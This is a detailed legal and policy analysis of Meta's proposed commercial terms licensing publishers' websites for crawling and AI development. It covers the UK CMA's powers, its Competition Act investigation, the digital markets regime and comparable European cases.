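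"Irreversible" also needs qualifying because developers replace their models often. A publisher that won its case could ask Meta to leave its articles out of the next model. Their influence would then fade from Meta's products over a year or two, unless Meta trained the new model on text that the old one had written. Leaving the articles out would not help with a model that Meta had already released for download, as it did with Llama, because nobody can recall the copies.

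The 2025 settlement between book authors and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows what a successful claimant can expect. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book, and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but it kept the models.

Rosewell's argument also depends on Meta training on the pages. Meta had deleted "train" from the clause three days before Press Gazette published Rosewell's comment. If Meta used crawled pages only to keep product details accurate, as it said it would, it could reverse nearly all the effects by deleting its copies. But if "develop" includes training, as the media lawyer Matt Topic thought, the argument still holds for models that write advertisements. MOW would then have had to show that Meta was likely to use the permission to train such models, and Meta holds the evidence for that.

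A suspension also could not have removed publishers' work from models that already contained it, and Meta had been crawling public web pages for some time. The new permission would have made the most difference to articles behind paywalls, which Meta's ordinary crawlers should not have been able to read. Rosewell's case for urgency is therefore stronger for subscription publishers than for those whose whole archives are free to read.

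### What a suspension requires

A temporary order of this kind is an interim measure under UK competition law. Section 35 of the Competition Act 1998 allows the CMA to give a company directions if it considers urgent action necessary to prevent "significant damage to a particular person or category of person" or to protect the public interest. The CMA must already have opened a formal investigation, for which it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has broken competition law. Before giving a direction, it must tell the company in writing what it proposes to order and why, and let the company respond. A direction can last until the investigation ends. If the company disobeys, the CMA can fine it up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

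MOW had made its request by 22 October, but the CMA could not grant it without an open investigation, and it did not open one until 30 October, the day the terms were originally due to take effect. To suspend them in time, the CMA would have had to open the case about a week earlier and give Meta only a few days to reply. The Act sets no minimum reply period, so this was legally possible, but Meta would almost certainly have challenged the order as unfair.

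In other respects MOW had an easier task in London than in Brussels. Abu-Fadel described the test for interim measures as a risk of serious and irreparable harm. This is the EU standard, which requires harm to competition itself. The UK had a similar test until April 2014, when Parliament replaced "serious, irreparable damage" with "significant damage". The CMA's guidance accepts that the damage can be temporary and that a financial loss can qualify, depending on the size of the business that suffers it. MOW therefore had to show the CMA that publishers would lose a significant amount before the investigation finished, but did not have to prove that training is irreversible. Investigations into abuse of dominance often take years.

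A small newspaper with no prospect of a licensing deal would have struggled to identify any income it was about to lose. A publisher already negotiating with Meta would have had a stronger claim, particularly if Meta had lowered its offer after announcing the terms.

The irreversibility argument was essential in Brussels, but the publishers' own case for payment weakens it. Courts generally treat a loss of money as reparable because the injured party can claim damages later. Publishers have argued for several years that AI companies should pay for their content, and some have agreed prices, including News Corp with Meta. Stronger evidence that AI rights have a market value makes it easier for Meta to answer that damages would repair the harm. A small publisher could reply that it might not survive long enough to collect them.

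UK regulators have used section 35 very rarely. In February 2006 the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, stopped the London Metal Exchange from extending the hours of its electronic trading platform after a rival complained. It withdrew the order less than three months later, after receiving more evidence. In September 2020 the CMA used the power to make British Airways, American Airlines and their partners keep their existing promises about transatlantic routes during the pandemic. Both orders kept existing arrangements in place, as suspending Meta's new terms would have done.

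Italy offers a closer comparison. In December 2025 its competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, about four weeks after widening an existing investigation to cover those terms. A competition regulator can therefore make Meta suspend business terms quickly, but the Italian authority had an existing investigation to build on, which the CMA did not have in October.

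The CMA did not order interim measures when it opened the case. Its announcement mentioned its power to do so in a note to editors, but the timetable in the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026) listed only "rapid initial information gathering" and engagement with Meta and others, from October 2026 to January 2027. Meta had already postponed the terms twice, so the CMA would have found it hard to argue that an order was urgent. If Meta set a new date, the urgency would return, and the CMA could then move faster because its investigation is already open.

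Tameez reports that media organisations in Norway and Brazil went to court instead and won preliminary injunctions blocking the terms. A UK publisher could have applied for one in the High Court, but it would normally have had to promise to compensate Meta if Meta later won at trial. Given Meta's size, that promise would be frightening for a small newspaper. A complaint to the CMA involves no such risk, which may be why UK publishers appear to have relied on the regulator.

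### The NMA's campaign

The News Media Association (NMA) could speak for newspapers with more authority than MOW. In its response to an earlier CMA consultation, the NMA said its members published around 900 titles, from the Financial Times to the Monmouthshire Beacon, in a sector worth £4 billion.

Theo Bamber became the NMA's chief executive in April 2026 and soon criticised the government. In a speech at The Press Awards, reported in InPublishing's *New NMA CEO calls on Ministers to stop ‘dithering’ over digital markets*, Bamber complained that technology companies were making enormous revenues from journalism they did not pay for. The NMA later opposed a government plan to make platforms give trustworthy news more prominence. According to InPublishing's *Government’s prominence plans risk press freedom, warns News Media Association*, it wanted ministers to back the CMA against the platforms'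 market power instead. Meta's terms gave the NMA a new, easily explained example for this campaign.

Bamber's first statement called the terms a "shameless landgrab" and accused Meta of "the worst kind of arrogant tech platform bullying". Brooker's interview with Bamber, published on 4 November, described publishers as "shocked and disgusted". Bamber was still describing the terms as a demand for content to train AI, almost three weeks after Meta had removed the word "train". That description is defensible if "develop" covers training, but Bamber presented a disputed interpretation as settled.

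The complaint that Meta was "holding news publishers over a barrel" is more durable because it concerns whether publishers could refuse the terms, and so doesn't depend on what Meta would do with the content. The CMA raised a similar concern, saying that requiring publishers to accept the terms might amount to an unfair trading condition, however Meta then used their articles.

Bamber also told Brooker that Meta's delay was "not a solution". Meta had by then promised to consult publishers, and a day later it paused the terms indefinitely, which reduced the immediate danger. But Meta had not withdrawn the terms or said it would drop the crawling clause, and its existing advertising terms already allowed some crawling. The CMA evidently did not think the delay settled the matter, because it opened its case after Meta's second postponement and included the existing terms.

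The NMA asked the CMA to challenge the terms using its powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Those powers were poorly suited to the immediate dispute because the main ones apply to companies with strategic market status, which Meta did not have. This designation lets the CMA set rules for how a powerful technology firm behaves. The CMA said it had only limited powers under the regime over firms without the designation, and that its board would consider the next candidates in spring 2027.

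The request makes more sense as a longer-term one. The News Media Association's *Digital Markets* argues that Facebook should be next in line for designation, and Google's case shows what publishers could gain. Google has strategic market status in search. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* describes how, on 3 June 2026, the CMA required Google to let publishers opt out of both its AI summaries and the use of their material to train its models. A similar rule for Meta would give publishers the choice that the Commercial Terms denied them. But the CMA took almost 17 months to reach that decision after it began investigating Google's status. If it began work on Meta in April 2027 and took as long, publishers would get their rule around September 2028.

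The Federation of Small Businesses complained separately to the CMA about Meta One, a new subscription service for businesses. It was worried about the effect on small firms that post external links on Facebook and Instagram without subscribing. The CMA asked Meta for information but did not include the issue in its investigation. The issue also matters to publishers, because a newspaper's Facebook Page consists largely of links to its own website. Charging for those links or restricting them would reduce what a publisher gets from the platform in return for accepting its terms.

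### The response from ministers and other politicians

By 21 October, UK politicians had joined German publishers in calling on regulators to pause the terms, according to the chronology in Tameez. Baroness Fleet, a Conservative peer and former editor of the Evening Standard, raised the terms with the CMA in the House of Lords. The NMA then wrote to ministers urging them to back the regulator, the trade magazine InPublishing reported on 30 October. No minister appears to have backed it publicly by early December.

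Ministers had already supported the CMA's powers in general terms. In May 2025 the government published a strategic steer, a statement of priorities that the CMA must consider but need not follow. The News Media Association's *Government Expects CMA To Use DMCC Act Tools* (2025) welcomed it as a clear expectation that the CMA would use all its tools, including its new digital powers. In the same steer, the government also asked the CMA to support growth and investment, which a large technology company could cite just as easily.

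Bamber called the CMA "the best placed regulator in the world to compel Meta to change course", but thought it needed "very public and full-throated" support to take on companies of this size. Earlier events help explain this concern. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business, on an interim basis, because they wanted more emphasis on growth. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. Praising a case against Meta would have risked a trade dispute, so ministers' silence may have reflected caution more than disagreement with publishers.

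It is less clear that ministers' public backing would have helped the case itself. Ministers can't tell the CMA how to decide a Competition Act investigation, and if they had campaigned for a particular result, Meta could have argued on appeal that politics had influenced the decision. The CMA opened its investigation on the day InPublishing reported the NMA's letter, so it evidently did not need a minister's endorsement to begin. Ministers' support might matter more later, if the CMA had to impose a remedy that Meta and the American government both opposed.

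Ministers could have helped publishers more directly by changing copyright law. Parliament could provide, for example, that a licence to use someone's website for AI has no effect unless the owner agrees to it separately from any other contract. Because this would apply to every platform, it would address Bamber's fear of a precedent better than a ruling against Meta alone. But the government said in March that it no longer had a preferred option on copyright and AI, and new legislation could not have been in place before Meta's deadline.

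## What the regulator told the House of Lords

On Tuesday 20 October, ten days before Meta's terms were due to take effect, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its executive director for digital markets, Will Hayter, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Cardell had offered in July to appear with Hayter in the autumn to discuss their digital markets work. The CMA letter making the offer covered Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon but did not mention Meta, so Meta was probably not the reason for the hearing.

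The officials told the committee that they were concerned about Meta's terms and were asking the company about them, but they did not promise to stop the terms. The CMA's newest powers over technology companies did not extend to Meta, and the CMA had not yet decided whether to use its older powers.

### The exchange with Baroness Fleet

Baroness Fleet, the former Evening Standard editor, told the officials that the terms would affect "almost every UK news publisher". She called them "clearly uncompetitive leverage of Meta's strategic market position", Tobitt reported in Press Gazette. In competition law, leverage means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. She was accusing Meta of using publishers' need for Facebook and Instagram to obtain material for its other products.

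Hayter did not adopt that description, replying "I hear that characterisation" and adding that publishers were making very much that complaint. Officials who may later judge a case usually speak this carefully, because the company can use any sign of a settled view against them on appeal. Cardell went slightly further and said, "We share at face value the concerns", apparently meaning that the concerns looked justified at first sight. But Cardell added that the CMA still needed to understand the change better.

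Cardell told the committee that the CMA had heard about the terms "last week", around the time of Nieman Lab's first report and nearly two weeks after Meta's notice appeared in Business Suite. The CMA wrote to Meta on Monday 19 October to ask for information, and Hayter was due to meet the company on Wednesday 21 October. Tobitt names Hayter as the author of the letter, but Cardell said "I've written to them", so it probably went out in Cardell's name. Hayter said the CMA had also been talking to publishers and had heard "more private versions" of their concerns. Some may prefer to complain in private because they rely on Facebook for readers.

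The headline of Tobitt's article attributes the phrase "very alive" to the "UK competition watchdog", but Cardell most likely said it. The article's web address, which often preserves an earlier headline, has "UK competition chief", and the opening sentence quotes the chief executive as saying that the CMA was taking Meta's plan "very seriously". Being alive to a risk only means being aware of it, so the phrase did not commit the CMA to act. Cardell said more specifically that once the CMA understood the terms, it would "think about" what steps it could take, through "informal engagement, formal engagement".

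Informal engagement means letters, meetings and persuasion, which a company can usually disregard without breaking the law. Formal action uses a legal power, such as opening an investigation or issuing an order. By 20 October the CMA had taken only informal steps, but these may have had some effect. Within a week of Hayter's meeting, Meta postponed the terms to 20 November, and the CMA later said this followed its "active engagement". Publishers in several countries were complaining at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the CMA contributed.

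### Why the CMA could not simply stop the terms

The CMA cannot cancel a contract just because it looks unfair. It had two main legal routes to an order against Meta, and on 20 October it was not ready to use either. It had not opened the investigation it needed for interim measures under the Competition Act. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it could enforce rules written for a particular company only if that company had strategic market status.

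Tobitt reported that the CMA could not take formal action to stop the changes because Meta lacked this status. That is correct for the 2024 Act but too broad, because the CMA also has powers under the Competition Act and used them to open an investigation ten days later.

Strategic market status would still have made the CMA's task easier. In a Competition Act case, the CMA has to show that Meta is dominant in a market and that its terms abuse that position. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA assesses a company's market power and sets rules for it before a dispute arises, so in a dispute it only has to show that the company broke a rule.

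Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can investigate whether to give a company the status and require the company to supply information for that purpose. Neither step would have prevented Meta from introducing its terms on 30 October.

### How the digital markets regime works

The regime came into force on 1 January 2025. The CMA designates a company for a particular digital activity, as National Technology News' *CMA quizzed as new digital markets competition regime comes into force* explains. Google's status in search, for example, does not extend to YouTube.

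The process begins with a designation investigation, which the CMA normally has nine months to complete and can extend by up to three. To designate a company, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses depend on it. The company must also have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, and Meta easily exceeds the worldwide figure. The CMA must consult the public on its proposed decision.

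Designation lasts five years. It is not a finding of wrongdoing and does not change the company's contracts. The CMA changes the company's behaviour through conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company. Each rule must serve at least one of three aims (fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency) and belong to one of the types the Act permits. Before imposing a rule, the CMA must consult on it, consider how consumers would benefit and show that it is proportionate.

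If the CMA suspects that a company has broken a rule, it can open a conduct investigation, which should normally take no more than six months. It can order the company to comply and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In some payment disputes, the CMA can, as a last resort, ask each side for a final offer and choose one. This could help a publisher whose negotiations with a platform have stalled, but only if the platform has already broken a rule about fair payment.

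The CMA can also make an interim order during a conduct investigation if the matter is urgent and it suspects that the company has broken an existing rule. Suspending Meta's terms would therefore have required both designation and a rule already in force that covered them, such as a requirement to offer businesses fair and reasonable terms.

By late 2026 the CMA had designated two companies, both in October 2025. It designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Neither company appealed, according to the regulatory news service MLex. A fourth investigation, into Microsoft's business software, was under way, with a final decision due in February 2027, according to Cardell's July letter. The CMA had not designated Meta because it had never opened an investigation into whether to do so.

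### What the CMA required of Google

Publishers had faced a similar problem with Google. Its search crawler collected their pages for ordinary search results, but Google also used those pages in its AI products. A publisher could block the crawler, but its articles would then largely disappear from the search results that brought it readers.

The CMA responded on 3 June 2026 with its first conduct requirement. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out concerns that publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their content, too little information about that use, and too little credit when their work appeared in AI answers.

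Google must now let publishers keep content it collects for search out of its AI products. The right covers training, including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on more specific material. It also covers grounding, in which a model looks up a page to help answer a question. Publishers can refuse these uses in Google's search features, such as the AI Overviews above its results, and in products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. Google must not respond by ranking a publisher's pages lower in its ordinary search results.

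The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also lists duties for Google to explain how it uses the content, give publishers figures on how people engage with it in AI search features, and attribute it clearly, with a way for readers to reach the source.

Publishers influenced the CMA's final version, which covers fine-tuning. The January draft did not clearly do so, and many respondents warned that Google could fine-tune its models on articles that publishers had withheld from grounding. Many also wanted separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding so they could negotiate over each one. The CMA said it had not yet seen a convincing case for controls that detailed.

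The requirement was in force by December 2026, but Google did not yet have to offer every control. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google needed nine months, until about March 2027, to implement controls over individual pages in search. Google expected to launch other parts of its new search control in June 2026. It also told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content that had entered its models before a publisher opted out. That supports James Rosewell's argument that publishers need to be able to refuse before training starts.

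The rule doesn't require Google to pay for the content it uses. In its 2025 plan for regulating Google, the CMA gave publisher controls early priority and left fair payment terms until later, according to Hausfeld's *Broken News*, an analysis by a law firm. In the News Media Association's *NMA Responds To CMA Announcement Proposing SMS Designation For Google Search* (2025), its then chief executive, Owen Meredith, argued that the CMA should not delay the payment rule. ("SMS" stands for strategic market status.)

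The CMA expects publishers to be in a stronger negotiating position if they can withhold their articles from Google. Cardell said in her July letter that the CMA would monitor what Google paid publishers and was ready to do more, including work on payment, if they were not getting a fair exchange. Whether the controls raise payments will depend partly on how many publishers are prepared to use them, since Google loses little if only a few do.

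### What a similar rule for Meta would need

The CMA would first have to choose which activity to designate Meta for, probably social media, digital advertising or both. The rule could still apply beyond Facebook and Instagram. The Google requirement covers AI products outside search because Google collected the content through its search crawler. By the same reasoning, a rule for Meta could cover any product that used content Meta had obtained as a condition of running a Facebook Page.

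The Act permits rules that stop a designated company from requiring or encouraging customers to use one of its products alongside another. The CMA relied partly on this power to separate Google's AI services from its search engine. The power fits Meta less well, because a newspaper that licenses its website to Meta isn't obviously using a second Meta product. The Act also permits rules requiring fair and reasonable terms, which would probably be a safer basis for regulating Meta.

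The main obligation could be a short requirement that Meta let a business keep its accounts without authorising Meta to crawl its website. To make that choice effective, the rule would also need to stop Meta from showing publishers' posts to fewer people or charging them more for advertising if they refused.

The definitions would be harder to write. In its response to the CMA's proposals for Google, Movement for an Open Web warned that Google could avoid its obligations by rebranding products or collecting content in another way. Meta could do the same if the rule relied on a phrase such as "advertising and business products". The CMA could reduce that risk by applying the rule to all content collected under the contract, whatever product Meta used it in.

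The table shows when publishers could expect a rule if the CMA's board chose Meta in spring 2027 and the CMA opened an investigation in mid-April and worked at the same pace as it did with Google.

| Step | Google search | Meta at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Designation investigation opens | 14 January 2025 | April 2027 |
| Designation | 10 October 2025 | January 2028 |
| CMA proposes a publisher rule | 28 January 2026 | April 2028 |
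| CMA imposes the rule | 3 June 2026 | September 2028 |
| Page-level controls due | About March 2027 | About June 2029 |

The CMA could move faster, and might impose a rule in early 2028, because the Act allows it to consult on the rule while still deciding whether to designate a company. A ban on requiring account holders to allow crawling would not need a long implementation period, because Meta would only have to change its contract. Page-by-page controls would take longer to build.

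Meta might also offer changes to avoid a formal rule. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, another law firm's analysis, reports that the CMA accepted commitments from Apple and Google on how they review and rank apps about four months after designating them for their mobile platforms. But the board might choose a different company in spring 2027, and Meta could challenge a designation at the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

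### Whether the CMA should have designated Meta sooner

The CMA had known about Meta's market power since at least July 2020, when it found in a study of online advertising that Facebook took more than half of UK spending on display advertising, which includes banners and video. While the government was designing the regime, the CMA and Ofcom advised ministers in *Platforms publishers advice* on how an enforceable code could govern platforms' dealings with publishers.

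Publishers also asked for action on Facebook as soon as the regime began. On 7 January 2025, the News Media Association's *NMA Calls On CMA To Prioritise Google Search For SMS Designation* (2025) named Facebook as a priority, along with Google's search and advertising technology and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. Cardell and Hayter appeared before the same Lords committee that afternoon, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). National Technology News reported that the CMA planned to investigate three areas of digital activity within six months. The CMA began with search and mobile platforms but did not open an investigation in a third area until 2026.

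By then the CMA had another opportunity to investigate Meta. Cardell said early in 2026 that the CMA would consider a further designation by the end of March, according to MLex. Its next investigation was into Microsoft. Menon (2026), in *Curb antitrust enforcement risk, UK lawmakers say in report on CMA chair*, reported that a committee of MPs wanted the government to make clear that it expected "rigorous implementation" of the CMA's digital markets powers.

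The CMA had good reasons to start with Google, which the NMA itself had listed first. Google was already using publishers' articles in AI answers that could replace visits to their sites, while Meta's crawling clause became public only in October 2026. Facebook had also become a much smaller source of readers. The CMA's powers were untested, and an early defeat in court could have weakened the whole regime. Neither Apple nor Google appealed its designation, which is some evidence that the CMA had prepared those cases well.

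The CMA was also under pressure not to burden business. *The European Antitrust Agenda*, by Espinoza, Connor and colleagues, noted that the CMA was preparing its Apple and Google decisions while the government was pushing for growth. When the CMA consulted on guidance for the regime, Meta argued that services like its own help businesses grow by reducing their marketing costs. Many small firms would agree, but a business that benefits from cheap advertising may still have little power to refuse its terms.

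Meta's market power was also easier to dispute than Google's in search. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, partly because Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. The judge applied a different legal test, but Meta could use much of the same evidence to contest a UK designation. Microsoft was a reasonable alternative, since hundreds of thousands of UK businesses and public bodies use its software every day.

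At the pace it set with Google, the CMA would have had to open a case against Meta by about mid-June 2025 to have a rule ready by 30 October 2026. If it had opened the case at the end of June 2025, as the third area in its original plan, it would have produced a rule in mid-November 2026, just after the terms were originally due to take effect. If it had chosen Meta over Microsoft in 2026, it would not have decided on designation until about February 2027. Any rule would also have had to be broad enough to cover a clause that Meta had not yet published.

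Starting with Google was sensible, even though it left publishers exposed to Meta. The decision to investigate Microsoft next is harder to assess, because the CMA could not have known in early 2026 what Meta would propose that October. Its board will know about Meta's proposal when it meets in spring 2027. By then, publishers should have the full set of Google controls, which would remove one reason for delaying action on Meta.

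## The Competition Act investigation

Meta did not have strategic market status, so the CMA used its older powers. On 30 October 2026 it opened an investigation under the Chapter II prohibition, the Competition Act 1998's ban on abusing a dominant market position. The CMA has decided that it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but it has not found that Meta broke the law.

To find a breach, the CMA would have to show that Meta is dominant in a UK market, that its terms abuse that position and that the abuse may affect trade in the UK. The CMA has already done much of the work on dominance, at least for advertising. It will probably be harder to prove that the terms are unfair, partly because no UK court appears to have ruled on a contract in which a platform takes a licence to its customers' websites.

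### What the case covers

The CMA named Meta Platforms, Inc., Facebook UK Limited and Facebook Ireland Limited (now Meta Platforms Ireland), and said it might add other companies in the group. It said in its press release that the terms could let Meta collect content from businesses' websites and use it in its own products, including AI features, without giving those businesses a choice. The CMA thought that making thousands of UK businesses accept this might unlawfully impose unfair trading conditions. Its inquiry into the Meta One subscription and external links is separate.

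The CMA described what the terms would allow Meta to do. Rijo (2026) noted in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* that the CMA did not use the words "crawl", "scrape" or "train". Another edit like the deletion of "train" on 16 October would therefore probably not remove the clause from the investigation.

According to the CMA's case page, the investigation covers Meta's "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms". Two days before the case opened, Meta had announced a pause in rolling out the revisions. If the CMA had looked only at the revisions, Meta could have argued that it had not yet imposed them. The pause doesn't end the part of the case about the existing terms, because those terms already bind businesses.

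The connection between the existing terms and crawling is less clear. The March 2024 Commercial Terms have no crawling clause. A version from January 2022, which appears in the CMA's *Investigation into Meta's use of data* (2023), let Meta keep a business's advertisements and Page posts for "product improvement". Meta's permission to crawl advertisers' sites is in its separate advertising terms. The CMA wrote "commercial terms" without capitals and described them broadly, as terms for businesses using Meta's platforms and services, so it can probably examine the advertising terms too. If it can't, the part of the case about existing terms would mostly concern posts and advertisements, which matter less to publishers than their archives.

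The CMA is gathering information until January 2027 and can require companies to hand over documents during that time. It may therefore learn what publishers could not, such as which pages Meta's crawlers copied and which products used them. It does not appear to have announced any further step by early December.

Meta told Reuters there were "no grounds" for an investigation (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*). A spokesperson said Meta had already committed not to change its terms without consulting publishers and others, and welcomed the chance to explain its approach. That commitment is relevant to the revisions but doesn't answer a complaint about terms already in force. Meta has not yet said publicly how it would contest dominance.

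### Whether Meta is dominant

In competition law, a company is dominant if it is strong enough to act largely as it likes, whatever its competitors and customers do. The CMA has to define a market before it can assess dominance, and it has not named one. Authorities often begin by imagining that a single company sold everything in a proposed market and raised its prices by 5% or 10%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow and should include whatever they would switch to. A Facebook Page is free, so the CMA would have to ask how businesses would react to worse terms, which is harder to measure.

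The easiest market for the CMA to use is digital display advertising, such as banners and sponsored posts. The CMA studied this market in its investigation from 2021 to 2023 into Meta's use of data from its advertising customers. It took the preliminary view that the market excluded search advertising, which reaches people already looking for a product, and traditional media such as print. It also had some evidence for a narrower market in display advertising on social media.

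Meta took 40–50% of UK display advertising revenue in 2020, 50–60% in 2021 and 40–50% in the first half of 2022. YouTube, the next largest supplier, had 5–10%. Among platforms that sell their own advertising space, as social networks do, Meta's share was 70–80% in 2020 and 60–70% in the first half of 2022. Under European case law, which UK courts still mostly follow, a company with more than half of a market is presumed to be dominant unless the circumstances are exceptional. Under UK guidance, dominance is unlikely if a company's share is below 40%. Meta's share was therefore close to the 50% threshold in the wider market and well above it in the narrower one.

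The CMA also considered why Meta's market shares had stayed so high. People join a social network because others are on it, and advertisers go where the users are, so a new rival has to attract both. Advertisers told the CMA that Meta was an important channel because of its reach and its detailed data about users. The CMA suspected that Meta was dominant on either market definition, but never had to prove it because Meta settled. The CMA's figures are now more than four years old, and it would need new ones.

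However, a newspaper that runs a Page but has never bought an advertisement is not a customer in the display advertising market, although the Commercial Terms apply to it. To cover such a newspaper directly, the CMA might define a market in services that let businesses reach social media users. The 2020 market study offers some support for finding Meta dominant in that market. Meta's platforms accounted for 73% of the time UK users spent on social media in February 2020, and people tended to use other platforms alongside Meta's rather than instead of them. A publisher that moved from Facebook to TikTok would therefore lose readers it couldn't find elsewhere.

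Publishers can also argue that many of them would have left if they had a realistic alternative, given how strongly they objected to the terms. Those objections are weaker evidence than they seem, because Meta postponed the terms before they took effect and nobody had to choose between accepting them and leaving.

Meta's best reply is that newspapers need Facebook less than they used to, since it sends them far fewer readers and they can also reach people through search, newsletters and their own apps. Meta would also argue that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's attention, a point that has already helped it in the United States. These arguments have some force in a market for reaching readers, but less in display advertising, where the CMA can infer little about Meta's power over advertisers from a newspaper's falling Facebook traffic.

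The CMA would probably do best to rely mainly on advertising. Many publishers buy advertisements from Meta, often to sell subscriptions. Publishers that don't could still benefit, because Meta uses the same contract for everyone and would have little reason to keep a separate version for newspapers that only have a Facebook Page.

### Whether the terms are unfair

A company can lawfully be dominant. But section 18(2)(a) of the Act prohibits dominant companies from imposing unfair prices or "other unfair trading conditions", as the law firm Macfarlanes' *Clarifying the boundaries of abuse of dominance* explains. The Act does not define "unfair", and courts have not settled on a single test. In *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2024), the Court of Appeal described two approaches. A court can compare the term with what the company could have obtained if it weren't dominant, or it can ask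 whether the term itself is unreasonable or disproportionate.

The CMA could compare Meta's terms with what smaller platforms ask of businesses. If TikTok and LinkedIn don't ask for a licence to their customers' websites, that would suggest Meta can demand one only because of its power. If they do, Meta could call the clause normal in the industry. Publishers might reply that a smaller platform can put a demanding term in its contract without being able to benefit much from it.

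The European case *BRT v SABAM* (1974) is closer to the publishers' situation than most modern ones. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and authors, made its members assign it their present and future copyrights, and it kept those rights for five years after a member left. The European Court of Justice held that a dominant society could commit an abuse by imposing obligations that were not absolutely necessary for its purpose and that unfairly restricted members' freedom to use their copyright. Meta also asked for copyright permission as a condition of a service, and set no end date for using what it collected. But Meta asked for a non-exclusive licence rather than ownership, which SABAM took, so a newspaper could still sell its articles to anyone else.

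Publishers can argue that the crawling clause is not necessary for providing Pages, because Meta has run them since March 2024 under terms without one. Meta would say that it has to visit websites to build link previews, check prices and detect scams. Those purposes explain some visits to some pages, but not why Meta would need a newspaper's archive, or accounts on its subscriber pages, to develop advertising tools.

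The CMA's 2023 decision gives Meta a better reply. The commitments that ended the earlier case stopped Meta using certain data from advertisers to compete with them, but expressly let it use the data to develop advertising services. The revised crawling clause is limited to "advertising and business products", so Meta could argue that it stayed within what the CMA had accepted. Publishers would answer that the 2023 case was largely about data from advertisers' use of Meta's tools, such as clicks on an advertisement, whereas articles are what a newspaper sells and are not produced by using Facebook.

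The CMA was also concerned in 2023 that advertisers had "little choice in practice" but to agree to Meta's terms. Publishers make the same complaint. Meta's best answer is that a newspaper could accept the contract, use robots.txt to keep the crawlers out and give up nothing. If Meta's records show that its crawlers have consistently obeyed robots.txt, the CMA would find it hard to show that publishers lost much. The term could still be unfair, because the contract does not oblige Meta to keep obeying the file.

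Meta can also cite a recent ruling on the limits of abuse. In 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears competition appeals and damages claims, dismissed a claim about boundary fares. These are cheaper train tickets for London Travelcard holders travelling beyond their zones. The claimant said that rail companies had imposed unfair trading conditions by doing too little to sell and publicise the tickets. The tribunal stressed that "competition law is not a general law of consumer protection", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Appeal Tribunal rejects consumer class action against train operating companies* reports the tribunal's view that a dominant company's failure to serve customers as well as it could is not necessarily an abuse.

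Meta could argue on this basis that an overly broad clause is a matter for contract law. But the rail companies had failed to promote a cheaper ticket, whereas Meta planned to require every business customer to grant it a new right. Competition Bulletin's *Boundary Fares* (2025) also argued that the decision left room for similar claims. The ruling would help Meta most if the CMA relied on how poorly Meta had explained the change, and much less if the CMA relied on the requirement that customers accept it.

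Publishers seem to have the better argument about necessity, but Meta is in a stronger position on harm while the revised terms remain on hold.

### Effect on UK trade and Meta's justification

The CMA should find the trade requirement easy to meet. The Act applies to an abuse that "may affect trade within the United Kingdom", and the CMA suspected in 2023 that Meta's advertising terms met this test. UK newspapers accept Meta's terms, buy its advertising and sell their journalism to UK readers. The word "may" covers potential effects as well as actual ones, which would answer any argument from Meta that terms it never introduced have had no effect on trade.

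The CMA also does not have to show that Meta copied articles in the UK, which publishers would usually have to show in a copyright claim, because the suspected abuse is imposing a contract on UK businesses.

Even if the terms look abusive, Meta can try to justify them. Under case law, a dominant company can defend its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary, for example for safety, or that its benefits to customers outweighed the harm. The company must provide the evidence, and the conduct must go no further than its purpose requires. Meta's best justification is probably fraud prevention. A criminal can advertise a harmless page on Facebook and then replace it with a scam, and Meta can catch this by checking the page again without warning. A contract that let all website owners refuse such visits would also let scammers avoid these checks.

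A publisher could accept that argument and still object to the clause. Meta could limit the compulsory permission to checking the pages that a business advertises or links to, and ask separately for permission to use other content to develop products. Meta's advertising terms already limit crawling to an advertiser's own domains and URLs, which suggests a narrower clause is workable. The CMA drew a similar distinction in 2023, when it let Meta continue using advertisers' data to keep its services safe. Unless Meta can show why a separate permission for product development would be impractical, its justification will probably cover only part of what it asked for.

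### The German and Gormsen cases

In February 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites. Users who refused could not have an account. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the authority to enforce the order in June 2020, largely because users had no real choice. Another German court then referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2023.

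The EU court held that a competition authority can consider a breach of data protection law when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position. It said that dominance does not automatically invalidate users' consent but is an important factor, and that the company must prove users consented freely. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need and still use the service. If necessary, the company can charge an appropriate fee for a version without that processing. Meta withdrew its remaining appeal in October 2024, after giving users more control over how it combined their data.

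The publishers' complaint has the same structure, since Meta would be using access to Facebook to obtain something from outside Facebook that it doesn't need to run the service. The Court of Appeal noted in 2024 that UK courts had received the German reasoning with "some measure of approval", and called the German Federal Court's judgment "a powerful indicator" that a similar claim was arguable here.

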